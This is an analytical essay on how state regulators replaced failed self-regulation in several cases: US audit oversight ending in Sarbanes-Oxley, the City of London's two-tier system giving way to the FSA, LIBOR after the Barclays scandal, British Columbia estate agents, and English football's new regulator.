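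Harvey Pitt, the SEC's new chairman, was meanwhile working on a replacement. Between December 4 and January 17 he held private meetings with the chief executives of the five largest firms. At a dinner on December 4, Bowsher learned that the AICPA and the SEC were discussing changes, and he asked to take part. The Board was assured that day and again on January 4 that both would consult it. Pitt left Bowsher a voice message on January 10, and Bowsher called back twice but did not reach him.

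On January 17, a few hours before Pitt's press conference, the AICPA's president told Bowsher by telephone that the new structure had no place for the Board. Pitt proposed that a new private body with a majority of public members take over discipline and quality reviews. The law professor John Coffee objected that the industry had designed its own regulator "in negotiations with its former lawyer", meaning Pitt.

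The Board voted unanimously on January 20 to dissolve itself. Bowsher (2002) wrote to Pitt the next day that its members felt they had "no other recourse". They thought that if they stayed on, the public would believe that somebody was still overseeing the firms and that the Board approved of the plan. They compared their decision to an auditor resigning from a client.

Pitt (2002) disputed this account in his reply, calling the assumption that the new structure would exclude the Board "incorrect" and urging Bowsher to reconsider. But Bowsher's version fits what the AICPA's president had told him, and Pitt had not answered when a reporter at the press conference asked about the Board's role. According to CFO, Pitt also argued that the AICPA's funding compromised the Board's objectivity. The Board itself had complained about that funding, but Pitt had drawn up his plan with the firms that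 controlled the money.

### What the Board said had gone wrong

Bowsher presented the Board's white paper, *The Road to Reform*, to the Senate Banking Committee on March 19. The first fault it lists is that the firms could cut off the Board's funds and had done so. It also criticizes discipline as slow and lacking legal powers, and notes that peer review had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby". Its other criticisms are that the public seldom got a frank account of why a well-known audit had failed, and that the whole structure had no mandate from Congress.

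The Board proposed a private institute created by law. The Treasury Secretary and the chairs of the SEC and the Federal Reserve would choose its chair, and companies would fund it through fees that the profession could not withhold. Every year, its own staff would review each firm that audited more than 100 public companies, and they could examine any part of the firm's work.

The Board's account is not neutral. *The Road to Reform* criticises the AICPA, several of the large firms and the SEC, but says little about the Board's own agreement to Andersen's clean report. Bowsher had also been a partner at Andersen from 1971 to 1981. GAO reached a similar verdict on the system, although Bowsher had once run GAO too. Its letter to the Senate that May, *Oversight Auditor Independence and Financial Reporting Issues*, called self-regulation "broken" and said that the SEC's oversight had also fallen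 short.

### WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Board closed on May 1, 2002, but its staff stayed on under its executive director to monitor the peer reviews still under way.

The House of Representatives passed an audit reform bill on April 24. On June 15, after a six-week trial, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). Later that month the Senate Banking Committee approved a stronger bill with a new oversight board for auditors. The SEC approved its own proposal for public comment on June 20. Under the draft rules, a company's accounts would not have met legal requirements unless its auditor belonged to a new Public Accountability Board. Investment Executive's *SEC proposes new board to oversee auditors* quotes a *New York Times* report that described the proposal as Pitt's attempt to "seize the initiative" from Congress.

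Five days later the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted wrongly recording about $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed its bill on July 15, according to a Congressional Research Service (2002) briefing, and both houses approved a final text on July 25. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which is legally a private non-profit body but is in substance a statutory regulator, because firms must register with it to audit public companies and it can inspect, fine or bar them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules, and companies pay for most of its work. The PCAOB's own staff annually inspect firms with more than 100 public clients, as the Public Oversight Board had proposed. The Act also barred audit firms from selling certain consulting services to their audit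 clients (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Congress did not adopt the Public Oversight Board's proposal that companies change their audit firm every seven years, and required only that the partners in charge rotate.

### Design, consulting or WorldCom

Andersen could pass review because reviewers left out the audits most likely to be bad and the disciplinary bodies had no legal powers. But Burton had pointed out the main flaws in this design by 1978, and the system ran for another 24 years. In 1996 GAO found that most firms had effective quality controls, though it also listed unsolved problems, including auditors' independence. Bad design made a scandal likely at some point, but it doesn't explain why the AICPA worked with the Board for most of those years and then obstructed it.

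The growth of consulting explains that change better. *The Road to Reform* dates the trouble to the late 1990s, when the firms greatly expanded the services they sold and the SEC began to question their independence. The firms then resisted the reviews that would have tested their independence, and the dispute spread to the negotiations over the Board's charter.

It is less certain that consulting income corrupted the audits themselves. Most of the expert panel thought that, with safeguards, a firm could sell auditing and consulting to the same client and stay objective. Paul Volcker, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought auditors rarely broke the rules outright in return for contracts, but he worried about subtler influences that they might not notice. Hiring also created ties between companies and their auditors, as at Enron, Waste Management and Global Crossing, where senior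 financial officers had come from the company's own audit firm.

Some scholars doubt that auditors deserved the blame. Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, argued that the case against Andersen and the new rules for the profession rested on "a theory unsupported by facts". The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but the charge concerned the destruction of documents, not the quality of its audits. Morrison's argument bears on whether the takeover was fair, but it is weaker against the evidence from before Enron, such as the 8,000 breaches and the refusal to pay for the special reviews.

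Self-regulation was already ending when WorldCom made its announcement. The Board had voted to close five months earlier, and the House, the Senate committee and the SEC had all backed a new overseer. The scandal affected how strong that overseer would be. The full Senate had not yet voted, so its bill could still have stalled or lost ground to the weaker House and SEC plans. Bowsher, who was advising the Senate bill's sponsors, told Carlino of *Accounting Today* that the House and the SEC had drafted "more moderate reform" when Enron and Andersen were the only issue.

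Without WorldCom, auditors might well have come under the board the SEC proposed. It would have had nine members, including up to three accountants, who could not vote on discipline. Because the SEC would have created the board by rule, a later SEC could have weakened it without an act of Congress.

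## Case history: the City of London's self-regulators, 1986 to 2001

The American auditors' scheme had no legal powers behind it, but from the late 1980s a body with powers from Parliament supervised the self-regulators of Britain's investment firms. The self-regulators still lost their role. In May 1997, less than three weeks after winning an election, a new government announced that it would replace them with a single statutory regulator for the City, as the British call their financial industry.

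### From a club to a two-tier system

Until the 1980s the City's markets mostly regulated themselves. The Stock Exchange told a government committee in the late 1970s that its authority came from the consent of the market's users, not from statute. The Bank of England acted as what Michael Taylor, in *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, calls the City's "chief prefect", enforcing informal discipline and representing the City to the government. Taylor, who had worked at the Bank, thinks this system depended on a network of people who shared ideas about how to behave. The network came under strain as foreign firms arrived after 1979 and privatisation created a new class of small shareholders.

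After a run of scandals, the government asked a law professor, Jim Gower, to review how the law protected investors. Gower thought a commission like the American SEC would be ideal, but he knew of the City's "rooted opposition to a commission". He instead proposed self-regulators that the government would authorise and monitor. Ministers then added another body between themselves and the self-regulators.

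The *Financial Services Act 1986* let the minister transfer most of his powers under the Act to a private company, the Securities and Investments Board (SIB). Both Houses of Parliament had to agree, and SIB's rules had to give investors adequate protection. The transfer took place in 1987. SIB then recognised five self-regulators, each for one kind of firm, and this became known as the two-tier system.

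| Self-regulator | Firms it covered | What happened before 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| The Securities Association | Stockbrokers and securities dealers | Merged in 1991 into the Securities and Futures Authority |
| Association of Futures Brokers and Dealers | Futures brokers and dealers | Merged in 1991 into the Securities and Futures Authority |
| Investment Management Regulatory Organisation (IMRO) | Fund managers | Continued |
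| FIMBRA | Independent financial advisers | Gave way in 1994 to the Personal Investment Authority (PIA) |
| LAUTRO | Life insurers and unit trusts that sold to the public | Gave way in 1994 to the PIA |

Under Schedule 2 of the *Financial Services Act 1986*, a self-regulator seeking recognition had to admit only "fit and proper" firms, have enough resources to monitor them, and offer appeals. The people who made and enforced its rules had to include enough outsiders to balance the members' interests against the public's. It also needed the power to stop a member from resigning to escape an investigation. An American audit partner, by contrast, could avoid the profession's restrictions by moving to a firm outside the scheme.

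These bodies were therefore supervised self-regulators, like FINRA. Taylor argues that true self-regulation had already ended in the City, because statute now set the terms. The government nevertheless emphasised the self-regulatory side to reassure a sceptical City. In *Financial Services and Markets Act*, the second part of his article, Taylor adds that the self-regulation label later gave the Labour opposition grounds for criticism whenever one of the bodies failed.

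### IMRO and the Maxwell pension funds

Robert Maxwell, who owned the Daily Mirror newspaper, died in November 1991. It then emerged that he had plundered his companies' pension funds. *Lamont takes regulators to task* (Nisse and Durman, 1992) gives the amount as about £450 million. According to the pensions magazine IPE, Maxwell moved assets between his companies and the funds as it suited him, and the funds bought large amounts of his company's shares.

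IMRO had admitted two Maxwell firms that managed pension money. It reviewed its own conduct, and Treasury minister Anthony Nelson summarised the results in a Commons debate in July 1992. He said IMRO had judged its performance "not good enough" (Hansard, 1992). Its staff had applied the monitoring procedures too literally, and senior people had not checked their work properly. IMRO also did not always watch members more closely after identifying them as high risk.

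SIB was harsher, finding that IMRO had been too ready to trust the people it dealt with and had paid too little attention to market talk about Maxwell. Paul Boateng, speaking for the opposition in the debate, said this undermined the case for self-regulation, since a self-regulator was supposed to be closer to the market than a government office could be.

IMRO's defenders rightly pointed out that it regulated the firms that managed pension money, while the trustees who were meant to protect the pensioners came under trust law. Auditors, banks and advisers had also failed. Nelson called the affair "wholly exceptional" and blamed the way the regulators had applied the system, not its structure.

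SIB had considered withdrawing IMRO's recognition, a step it had never before contemplated for a self-regulator. Nisse and Durman report that IMRO didn't know this until SIB made it public. IMRO survived, but its chairman resigned and SIB pressed its chief executive to leave before his planned retirement. IMRO also agreed to strengthen its monitoring and its rules on board members' private interests.

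SIB shared the blame. Boateng complained that it let the self-regulators assess their own performance instead of requiring outside examination. Van Koten modelled the same gap in oversight. Even so, Boateng asked for two self-regulators, one for firms that sold to the public and one for all other firms, rather than a statutory regulator.

### The 1993 review

Norman Lamont, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), asked SIB's new chairman, Andrew Large, to review how SIB did its job. Large published his review in May 1993 as *Financial services regulation: making the two tier system work*. He had considered a fully statutory system and rejected it.

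Lamont accepted this. According to Hansard (1993), he told Parliament that nobody had made the case for "such an extreme step at this stage", and that another upheaval would be costly for firms and investors when the benefits were far from certain. Under Large's plan, SIB would set standards for the self-regulators, check that they met them, publish a progress report every six months, and set up a unit to examine the cost of compliance. Large thought SIB could do all this without a new law.

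Lamont also told MPs that he would change his mind if SIB's powers proved inadequate, because that would mean SIB and the self-regulators had not achieved the co-operation on which the two-tier system depended.

The Independent's *View from City Road* (1993) was less impressed. It compared the review to a civil servant's report that tried not to upset anyone, and said that drafts had gone back and forth to the Treasury for weeks. Large chaired SIB, the body he was reviewing, so he was unlikely to recommend abolishing it. But a statutory system need not have threatened SIB, which took over the self-regulators' work four years later.

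### Personal pensions

The larger failure, in the sale of personal pensions, was already under way. The government had created these pensions in the mid-1980s, and people could take them from job to job. Life insurers sold about eight million of them between 1988 and 1995. Many buyers did not need one because they already belonged, or could have belonged, to an employer's scheme with guaranteed benefits and employer contributions. The Law Gazette says that nurses, teachers and council staff were among those who lost out.

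The regulators' rules already required salespeople to give "best advice" and recommend only suitable products. But some insurers paid their salesforces by commission alone and supervised them poorly. LAUTRO regulated the insurers and FIMBRA regulated independent advisers. In December 1993, more than five years after the selling began, SIB, which supervised both, published research confirming the extent of the problem. The harm was slow to appear because many buyers would not find out how much they had lost until they retired.

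Some MPs suspected that LAUTRO had been lenient with the Prudential, a large insurer and LAUTRO member. In July 1994 Paul Flynn's parliamentary motion, *Lautro And The Prudential* (1994), cited reports that LAUTRO had downgraded an investigation of the firm after its chief executive intervened. Twenty-nine MPs signed the motion, but it doesn't establish that the reports were true.

The PIA took over from LAUTRO and FIMBRA that summer. In the Lords debate *Pension Transfer Schemes*, recorded in Hansard, a speaker called it "a kind of hybrid institution", because SIB supervised it but it had to persuade pension firms to join and pay for it. The PIA thus depended on the firms that now had to compensate their customers. The Public Oversight Board in the United States had depended on auditors in a similar way, and they had used their control of its funds to stop an inquiry.

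SIB ordered firms to review their sales from April 1988 to June 1994 and compensate anyone who had lost money through bad advice. A court challenge to SIB's guidance delayed the work in 1995, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, 1995). The first deadline, for the most urgent cases, was December 1996, and a minister told the Commons that firms had dealt with only a tiny proportion of them by then (Hansard, 1998).

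| When | State of the pensions review |
|---|---|
| December 1993 | SIB's study suggested that up to 1.5 million sales were unsuitable and that compensation would cost about £4 billion |
| May 1997 | 600,000 victims, of whom 7,000 had received compensation |
| June 1999 | Firms had offered £2.7 billion to more than 401,000 people; the regulator expected a final cost of about £10 billion |
| Near the end of the review | About £11.5 billion to £11.8 billion for between 1.1 million and 1.7 million people |

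The last row gives a range because two trade publications attributed different figures to the new regulator. The higher pair comes from Professional Pensions' *FSA issues £12bn compensation* and the lower pair from Professional Adviser's *Pension holders repaid £11.5bn*. Taylor notes that the scale of the mis-selling also remained in dispute, because it depended on assumptions about investment returns and each buyer's needs.

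### Failures that belonged to the Bank of England

Two other scandals often listed among the City's failures in these years involved banks, which the Bank of England supervised under separate laws. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) closed in 1991, and an official inquiry by Sir Thomas Bingham found that the Bank of England had sometimes seemed reluctant to use its powers fully. Barings, an old merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, lost about £800 million. Taylor also treats Barings as an example of overlap, because the losses arose in the bank's securities arm and securities firms had a different regulator from banks.

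Public bodies had therefore missed large failures too. Taylor, citing the political scientist Michael Moran, adds that when the Bank gained legal powers over banks in 1979, the prime minister and Chancellor doubted it was a suitable supervisor. The announcement that ended the self-regulators also took that role away from the Bank. So these two scandals help to explain why the new regulator covered banks, but they are little evidence of whether self-regulation had failed.

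### The decision of May 20, 1997

Before the election, Labour's policy handbook promised only to "reform and strengthen the regulatory system" and simplify it. Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, went much further on May 20. He had already given the Bank of England control of interest rates. He now told the Commons that the Bank would hand banking supervision to an enlarged SIB, which would also take over the self-regulators' work.

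According to Hansard (1997), Brown said that splitting responsibility between SIB and the self-regulators was inefficient, confused investors and left it unclear who was accountable. He said a new statutory system would "put the public interest first". He also argued that banks, insurers and securities firms had become hard to tell apart, so one bank might have to report to five regulators. He promised to keep some industry involvement, and the law that followed created one panel of practitioners and one of consumers, both of which the regulator had to consult.

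His predecessor, Kenneth Clarke, complained about the haste and the missing details, and asked how one body would combine the separate skills of banking and insurance supervisors. He did not defend the self-regulators. Even the main opponents of their critics had apparently decided not to defend them, at least that afternoon.

The legislation was slow to follow the announcement. Parliament transferred banking supervision to SIB, by then renamed the Financial Services Authority (FSA), in the Bank of England Act 1998. The FSA worked under the self-regulators' existing powers until it had its own. The Treasury published a draft of the main bill in July 1998 and received comments from more than 220 organisations. The Treasury Committee reported on the draft in February 1999, and a joint committee of both Houses under Lord Burns reported in April and June.

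Burns's committee broadly supported the bill but worried about how much power it gave one body. The bill would let the FSA fine people for market abuse, and a lawyer who advised the committee thought the procedure might breach the European Convention on Human Rights. The government added safeguards, notably changes to the proceedings of the independent tribunal it had planned from the outset.

According to the official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the bill reached the Commons on June 17, 1999, and went through 35 sittings of a standing committee. It was the first public bill that Parliament carried over from one session to the next. It received Royal Assent on June 14, 2000, and the new Act replaced the old one on December 1, 2001, four and a half years after Brown's statement. Congress replaced the American auditors' scheme in about six months, but it was dealing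 with only one profession.

The FSA took over from nine bodies, only three of which were self-regulators: the PIA, IMRO and the Securities and Futures Authority. The others were SIB itself, the Bank's supervision branch, the Treasury's insurance directorate and three small agencies for building societies and friendly societies (member-owned savings and insurance bodies). The FSA kept SIB's legal form as a private company but was a statutory regulator in substance. The Treasury appointed and could remove its board.

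### What the industry wanted

By late 1996 some of the self-regulators' own leaders wanted to replace the system. Peter Rodgers (1996) reported in *Large opposes watchdog reform* that the chief executives of the PIA and the Securities and Futures Authority both supported two regulators, one to watch firms' financial health and one to protect consumers. Taylor proposed one version of this, called "Twin Peaks", so his account of the reform is partly that of a participant.

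These chief executives could lose their jobs, because Labour planned to fold their bodies into SIB. Rodgers says this threat had provoked the rival proposals. Large, whose body would grow under Labour's plan, nonetheless preferred to improve the existing system and called the alternatives "disruptive and time-consuming". Howard Davies, the Bank's deputy governor, also thought a big change would be too disruptive, but six months later he agreed to run the enlarged SIB.

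Trade associations supported the new law once the government had published it. Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (1999) records a debate in which Alan Milburn, the minister who presented the bill, read out endorsements from bodies for banks, insurers, unit trusts and futures firms. He chose quotations that helped his case, and by 1999 a firm that disliked the plan had more to gain from shaping it than from opposing it. The associations' support doesn't show that firms had asked for a statutory regulator before 1997.

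Still, their support makes commercial sense. A financial group with a bank, an insurer and a fund manager dealt with several rulebooks and several sets of inspectors, and under the bill it would have one of each. Economic models of self-regulation usually assume that members will police themselves to avoid a state takeover. Large groups in the City could expect a takeover to save them money, so the threat of one probably did little to make them strict. A small firm of advisers had less to gain because it already had only one regulator.

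### Scandal, overlap, cost or politics

Ministers played down the link to scandals, but *Labour swoops on City sleaze* in The Independent reported that many people saw the decision as punishment for the industry's slowness in compensating pension customers. Taylor thinks the pensions scandal harmed the self-regulators more than any other scandal did.

The sums help to explain why Maxwell's theft had not ended self-regulation, since compensation for mis-sold personal pensions came to about 25 times what he stole. Ministers could also call his fraud an exception because it was the work of one man, whereas the mis-selling involved ordinary sales by well-known companies over six years. The delay in compensating people probably mattered as much as the mis-selling. Lamont had said in 1993 that he was prepared to act if SIB's powers proved inadequate, and the missed deadline of December 1996 suggested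 that they were inadequate.

Labour argued that the self-regulators failed because industry-dominated boards held them back and because SIB's only sanction, withdrawing recognition, was too drastic to use. Taylor sets out this argument but considers it open to dispute. The Maxwell case is some evidence against it, because SIB brought about changes in IMRO's management, monitoring and rules without withdrawing its recognition. But SIB did that after the money had gone. The SEC can punish an American self-regulator without closing it, and comparable powers might have let SIB act earlier.

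Brown's main argument was the overlap between regulators, which was a real problem. But overlap better explains why the government put banks, insurers and securities firms under one body than why it abolished the self-regulators. Merging the self-regulators under a stronger SIB would also have reduced overlap, and mergers in 1991 and 1994 had already cut their number from five to three. Taylor notes that Labour often cited the SEC as its model, although the SEC relies heavily on self-regulators.

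In 1993 Lamont cited the expense of reorganising the system as a reason to keep it, while Brown cited its running costs as a reason to end it in 1997. Neither gave Parliament a figure for the savings.

The change of government probably decided the timing and form of the takeover. The Conservatives had created the two-tier system and stood by it after Maxwell. Labour had criticised the lack of a statutory commission since 1986, and it came to power with a large majority and a Bank of England bill that could include the first part of the reform. A re-elected Conservative government might have merged the remaining bodies or adopted something like Twin Peaks, since the self-regulators' own chiefs were asking for change, but it seems much less likely to have announced a single statutory regulator within three weeks of the election.

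The 1986 Act had also made a takeover easier. Parliament had placed a supervisor over the self-regulators to make them work, and this body already had legal powers, a rulebook and experience of every self-regulator. The government could enlarge it to replace them instead of starting afresh, so Ogus's doubt about the cost of a takeover carried less weight in Britain. Taylor goes further and says that the 2000 Act would not have been feasible without the 1986 one.

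## Three shorter takeovers: LIBOR, British Columbia estate agents and English football

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which replaced the City's self-regulators, had no direct power over LIBOR, an interest rate that banks set through their own trade association until a scandal in 2012. Estate agents in British Columbia lost their self-regulation in 2016, within months of a scandal reported in the press. English football clubs got a statutory regulator in 2025, nearly six years after a club's collapse prompted calls for one.

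### LIBOR

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Other lenders based their interest rates on it, so a company might agree to pay "three-month dollar LIBOR plus 0.2%" on a loan. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) valued the contracts that used it at $300 trillion or more.

The British Bankers' Association (BBA) ran LIBOR through a subsidiary. Each working day, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The data company Thomson Reuters checked the answers for gross errors and calculated the rate from them. The dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), which fined Barclays for its part in the LIBOR scandal, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest answers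 and averaged the other eight.

These answers were opinions, since a bank might not have taken out a three-month dollar loan that day. A BBA committee oversaw the process, but the BBA did not publish the members' names and had no regular procedure for checking answers against real loans. Martin Wheatley, who conducted the review, doubted that the committee had the staff, expertise or penalties to deal with a bank that cheated. Banks also sat on the panels voluntarily.

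Traders at the same banks held contracts that paid more or less depending on LIBOR. Between January 2005 and May 2009, Barclays' traders asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's answers for a high or low dollar figure at least 173 times. The FSA compared 111 requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. Barclays also passed on a request from a trader at another bank, who promised to open a bottle of Bollinger in thanks.

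On March 13, 2006, traders on one Barclays desk had contracts on about $80 billion whose payments depended on that day's three-month LIBOR, and they wanted the rate low. The colleague submitting the bank's figure wrote that he would go for 4.90%, "altho 91 is what I should be posting". The table shows the effect this could have, using invented submissions for the other 15 banks.

| Barclays' answer | Four lowest, dropped | Middle eight, averaged | Four highest, dropped | LIBOR |
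|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.91 (honest) | 4.88, 4.89, 4.89, 4.90 | 4.90 twice, 4.91 four times, 4.92 twice | 4.92, 4.93, 4.93, 4.94 | 4.91000 |
| 4.90 | 4.88, 4.89, 4.89, 4.90 | 4.90 three times, 4.91 three times, 4.92 twice | 4.92, 4.93, 4.93, 4.94 | 4.90875 |
| 4.80 | 4.80, 4.88, 4.89, 4.89 | 4.90 three times, 4.91 three times, 4.92 twice | 4.92, 4.93, 4.93, 4.94 | 4.90875 |

The rate falls by 0.00125 percentage points, which on $80 billion over three months is worth about $250,000 to the desk. If all four banks at 4.91 had submitted 4.90, the gain would have been $1 million. Dropping the extreme answers limits one bank's influence but does not remove it, because a very low answer pushes another bank's low answer into the average. This is why some of the traders asked for a figure that would get Barclays "kicked out" of the calculation.

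Banks also had a reason to understate their rates during the financial crisis, when a high answer suggested that a bank was in trouble. From September 2007 to May 2009, Barclays managers told staff to lower the bank's answers to avoid bad press.

The press and others voiced concerns about LIBOR in late 2007 and 2008, and the BBA responded with a review in June 2008 (Bank of England, 2012). Barclays' traders were still sending requests a year later. Barclays telephoned the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in March and April 2008, and the regulator's *FSA publishes its internal audit report* concluded that it should have considered whether banks were understating their rates. The audit attributed this failure to the distraction of the crisis and to LIBOR not being a regulated activity. The state's failure therefore came partly from leaving oversight of LIBOR to the trade association.

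On June 27, 2012, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined Barclays £59.5 million, down from £85 million because the bank settled early. The FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings* also lists American penalties of $200 million to the futures regulator and $160 million to the Justice Department. In December the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to American, British and Swiss authorities.

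The government asked Wheatley, an FSA managing director, to report by the end of September. He gave three reasons for removing the BBA. It depended too heavily on the banks, which supplied the figures, used the result and oversaw the process. Nobody systematically checked the controls inside those banks. And the BBA published neither the committee's membership nor any action it took against a bank. Many respondents to his consultation added that the BBA lobbied for the banks it was supposed to police.

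Wheatley had an interest in the outcome because he was about to run the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, which would gain powers over LIBOR. But most respondents accepted his diagnosis, and he did not propose that the state run the rate. He thought a private administrator would adapt it better to users' needs, and that nationalising one benchmark would set a precedent for others. He recommended making submitting to LIBOR and administering it regulated activities, making manipulation a crime the regulator could prosecute, and requiring the BBA to hand over the rate, which it later did.

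"The self-regulation of LIBOR has failed," said Treasury minister Greg Clark in HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*. The government accepted all of Wheatley's recommendations in October and added the LIBOR provisions to a financial services bill already in the House of Lords. The bill became law in December 2012, less than six months after the Barclays fine, and the new rules took effect the following April.

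### Estate agents in British Columbia

The Real Estate Council of British Columbia had much more formal authority than the BBA. It licensed and disciplined the province's estate agents under an act of the legislature, and the provincial Superintendent of Real Estate had some oversight of it. But it could fine an agent at most C$10,000 and a brokerage at most C$20,000, and it could not take away the profits of misconduct. It also had no authority over people who traded without a licence.

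In February 2016 newspapers reported on "shadow flipping" in Vancouver's overheated housing market. In an invented example, an owner agrees to sell a house for C$2 million, with completion months away. The buyer sells the contract for C$2.2 million to a second buyer, who sells it to a third for C$2.4 million. Only the third buyer completes the purchase, and the owner still gets C$2 million. The agent can earn a commission at every step, and the intermediate buyers avoid property transfer tax (Canadian Press, *Results Of Investigation Into B.C. Real Estate Flipping To Be Released*, Darpan, 2016).

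An agent whose duty was to get the owner the best price could therefore gain from a low first price. An agent who took 2.5% of each resale would have made C$115,000, more than ten times the largest fine. Even an agent certain of being caught would have profited, unless the Council also took away the licence.

The practice was legal, though. The official *Real Estate Regulatory Structure Review* (2018) notes that owners and buyers had always been able to assign contracts and still could afterwards. The Council was criticised for doing little to look for licensed agents who were profiting at their own clients' expense.

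In February the Council set up an Independent Advisory Group, chaired by the superintendent, Carolyn Rogers. In its June 28 report, the group made 28 recommendations, including maximum fines of C$250,000 for agents and C$500,000 for brokerages, and a power to strip offenders of their proceeds. In the invented example, an agent facing the C$250,000 fine and the loss of the C$115,000 could expect to profit only if the chance of getting caught was less than about one in three.

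On conflicts of interest, it recommended that the Council ban agents from representing both sides of a sale (dual agency) and from buying a stake in a property they were selling. Agents would have to explain to clients how they were paid. Any disclosure that an agent had a personal interest in a deal would go to the agent's managing broker for approval, and then to the Council.

The group expected the Council to survive and wanted people from outside the trade to hold half its seats. It also wanted the superintendent to assess the Council's performance regularly and the Council to take charge of unlicensed trading. But the next day Premier Christy Clark announced that self-regulation would end, saying the industry had had ten years to regulate itself and had failed, according to NEWS 1130's *Premier says BC ending self-regulation of real estate industry* (2016). Lawson Lundell's *The Report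 of the Independent Advisory Group* explained that a new full-time superintendent would take over the Council's regulation and rule-making.

Housing prices probably explain much of that difference. Press coverage had suggested that flipping made homes less affordable, and a provincial election was due in May 2017. Jonathan Gelderman, who worked in the industry, called it a "flawed notion" that banning dual agency and flipping would slow the rise in prices (*Real estate regulation report had hits and misses*, 2016). He defended dual agency but thought much of the report was good.

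The legislature passed the change at the end of July 2016, less than six months after the first reports. The Council kept its licensing and disciplinary work under a government-appointed board, so the province had two regulators, although the advisory group had wanted one. In 2021 the province merged them into the BC Financial Services Authority.

### English football

English football clubs own the leagues they play in. The 20 clubs of the Premier League vote on its rules, and 14 must agree to a change. The English Football League (EFL) runs the three divisions below. Both leagues vetted new owners and limited how much money clubs could lose. But the clubs had to approve any stricter rule, and the leagues had few ways to remove a bad owner after he bought a club. Deducting points from a club or expelling it also punished its supporters.

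Bury, a small club near Manchester, had been in the League since 1894. Steve Dale bought it for £1 in December 2018 without first showing the EFL that he could pay its bills. He never did, and the EFL expelled the club on August 27, 2019. The rule that an owner must have money was reasonable, but the EFL enforced it only after the sale, when the remaining penalty was expulsion, which harmed the town.

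The Premier League also found it hard to punish its richest clubs severely, because it depended on them for much of its income. On April 18, 2021, six of them joined six Spanish and Italian clubs in announcing a European Super League whose founders could never be relegated. Supporters protested outside the grounds, the government threatened to legislate, and all six English clubs pulled out within three days. That June the league settled with them for a total of £22 million, less than £4 million each.

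The Super League prompted the Conservative government to start the "fan-led review" of the sport that it had promised at the 2019 election. Tracey Crouch, a former sports minister, chaired the review, and in November 2021 it recommended an independent regulator with powers from Parliament. The government published a policy paper in February 2023 and introduced a bill in March 2024, but the bill fell when the prime minister called an election. The new Labour government introduced its own version that October, which became law as the Football Governance Act on July 21, 2025.

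According to Lewis Silkin's *The Independent Football Regulator* (2026), the leagues keep their own rules, but the regulator can scrutinise some of what they do, and the regulator's approach borrows heavily from the FCA's. The leagues no longer make the final decisions on clubs' finances and owners. All 116 clubs in the top five divisions must have a provisional licence to play in the 2027–28 season, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Independent Football Regulator publishes final licensing rules and guidance* (2026) reported. Applications opened on November 2, 2026, and close on February 26, 2027.

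*State of the Game*, a draft survey of the sport's finances published by the Independent Football Regulator in October 2026, found that 94% of the clubs lost money in 2025–26 and that more than a quarter would not last a month if their owner stopped funding them. Average losses in the Championship, the second division, had doubled in four years to £22 million. A new regulator has some incentive to describe the problem as urgent, but the losses grew while the leagues' own financial rules were in force.

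The football regulator then proposed that every club below the Premier League hold a month's wages in reserve. Gallagher (2026), in *Football regulator proposes reserves of more than £10m for some clubs*, reports that medium-risk clubs would also have to cover two months of operating losses, and high-risk clubs five months. A high-risk club losing £22 million a year would therefore need about £9 million on top of the wages. Clubs would have until 2030 to build up the reserves.

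The regulator will cost more than the government forecast. It wants a levy of £20.3 million a year, which includes the cost of 100 staff, while an earlier official assessment put its running costs at between £8 million and £10.2 million. *Premier League clubs face bulk of £20.3m regulator bill* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that most clubs would pay about 0.1% of their revenue and the richest up to £1.8 million each. The consultation on the levy closed on December 4, 2026. Until the licences take effect, there is little evidence on whether the regulator can prevent another failure like Bury's.

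### Speed, victims and resistance

| | LIBOR | British Columbia | English football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | June 2012 | February 2016 | August 2019 and April 2021 |
| Inquiry reported | September 2012 | June 2016 | November 2021 |
| Law passed | December 2012 | July 2016 | July 2025 |
| Time from scandal to law | Under six months | Under six months | Almost six years from Bury, over four from the Super League |
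| Organised victims | Few | Few, but wide public anger about housing | Yes, supporters' groups |
| Industry resistance | Little | Some, mainly over dual agency | Strong from the Premier League; the EFL was in favour |

The two fast takeovers relied mostly on existing regulators and laws. The FSA already regulated the banks and lacked power over only one of their activities, and British Columbia already had a superintendent and an act to amend. Football had no supervisor whose legal powers could be expanded, as the City had in the Securities and Investments Board, so the government had to design one. The LIBOR takeover took six months from the fine, but about five years from the first public doubts in late 2007.

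Football supporters were the best-organised victims in the three cases, and they waited longest for a state regulator. They knew at once when they had lost a club, and they had groups that could lobby for years. One was Fair Game, a fan-led coalition that campaigned throughout the bill's passage, according to its legal adviser, Bates Wells. People on the losing side of a LIBOR contract could not tell that a payment was slightly off, and Vancouver sellers often did not know that someone had resold their contract. Regulators in several countries investigated LIBOR, and journalists exposed the resales in Vancouver.

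Organisation may do more to help a slow reform survive than to speed it up. The football bill survived a general election and a change of government, and both main parties had backed a regulator by then. A reform that depended on brief press coverage would have been easier to drop.

The industries resisted most where their strongest members stood to lose most from a takeover. Banks lost little when they stopped running LIBOR, because they could go on using it, and many respondents to Wheatley's consultation were cautious mainly about the criminal penalties, which they feared would drive banks off the panels. The British Columbia Real Estate Association, the trade association for the province's agents, titled its July 2016 newsletter *Enhanced Consumer Protection on the Way*, which did not suggest strong resistance. Premier League clubs, however, will pay most of the football levy, and the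 Act lets the regulator step in if the leagues cannot agree on how to share television money. Many EFL clubs hoped to gain from that power, so the industry was divided.

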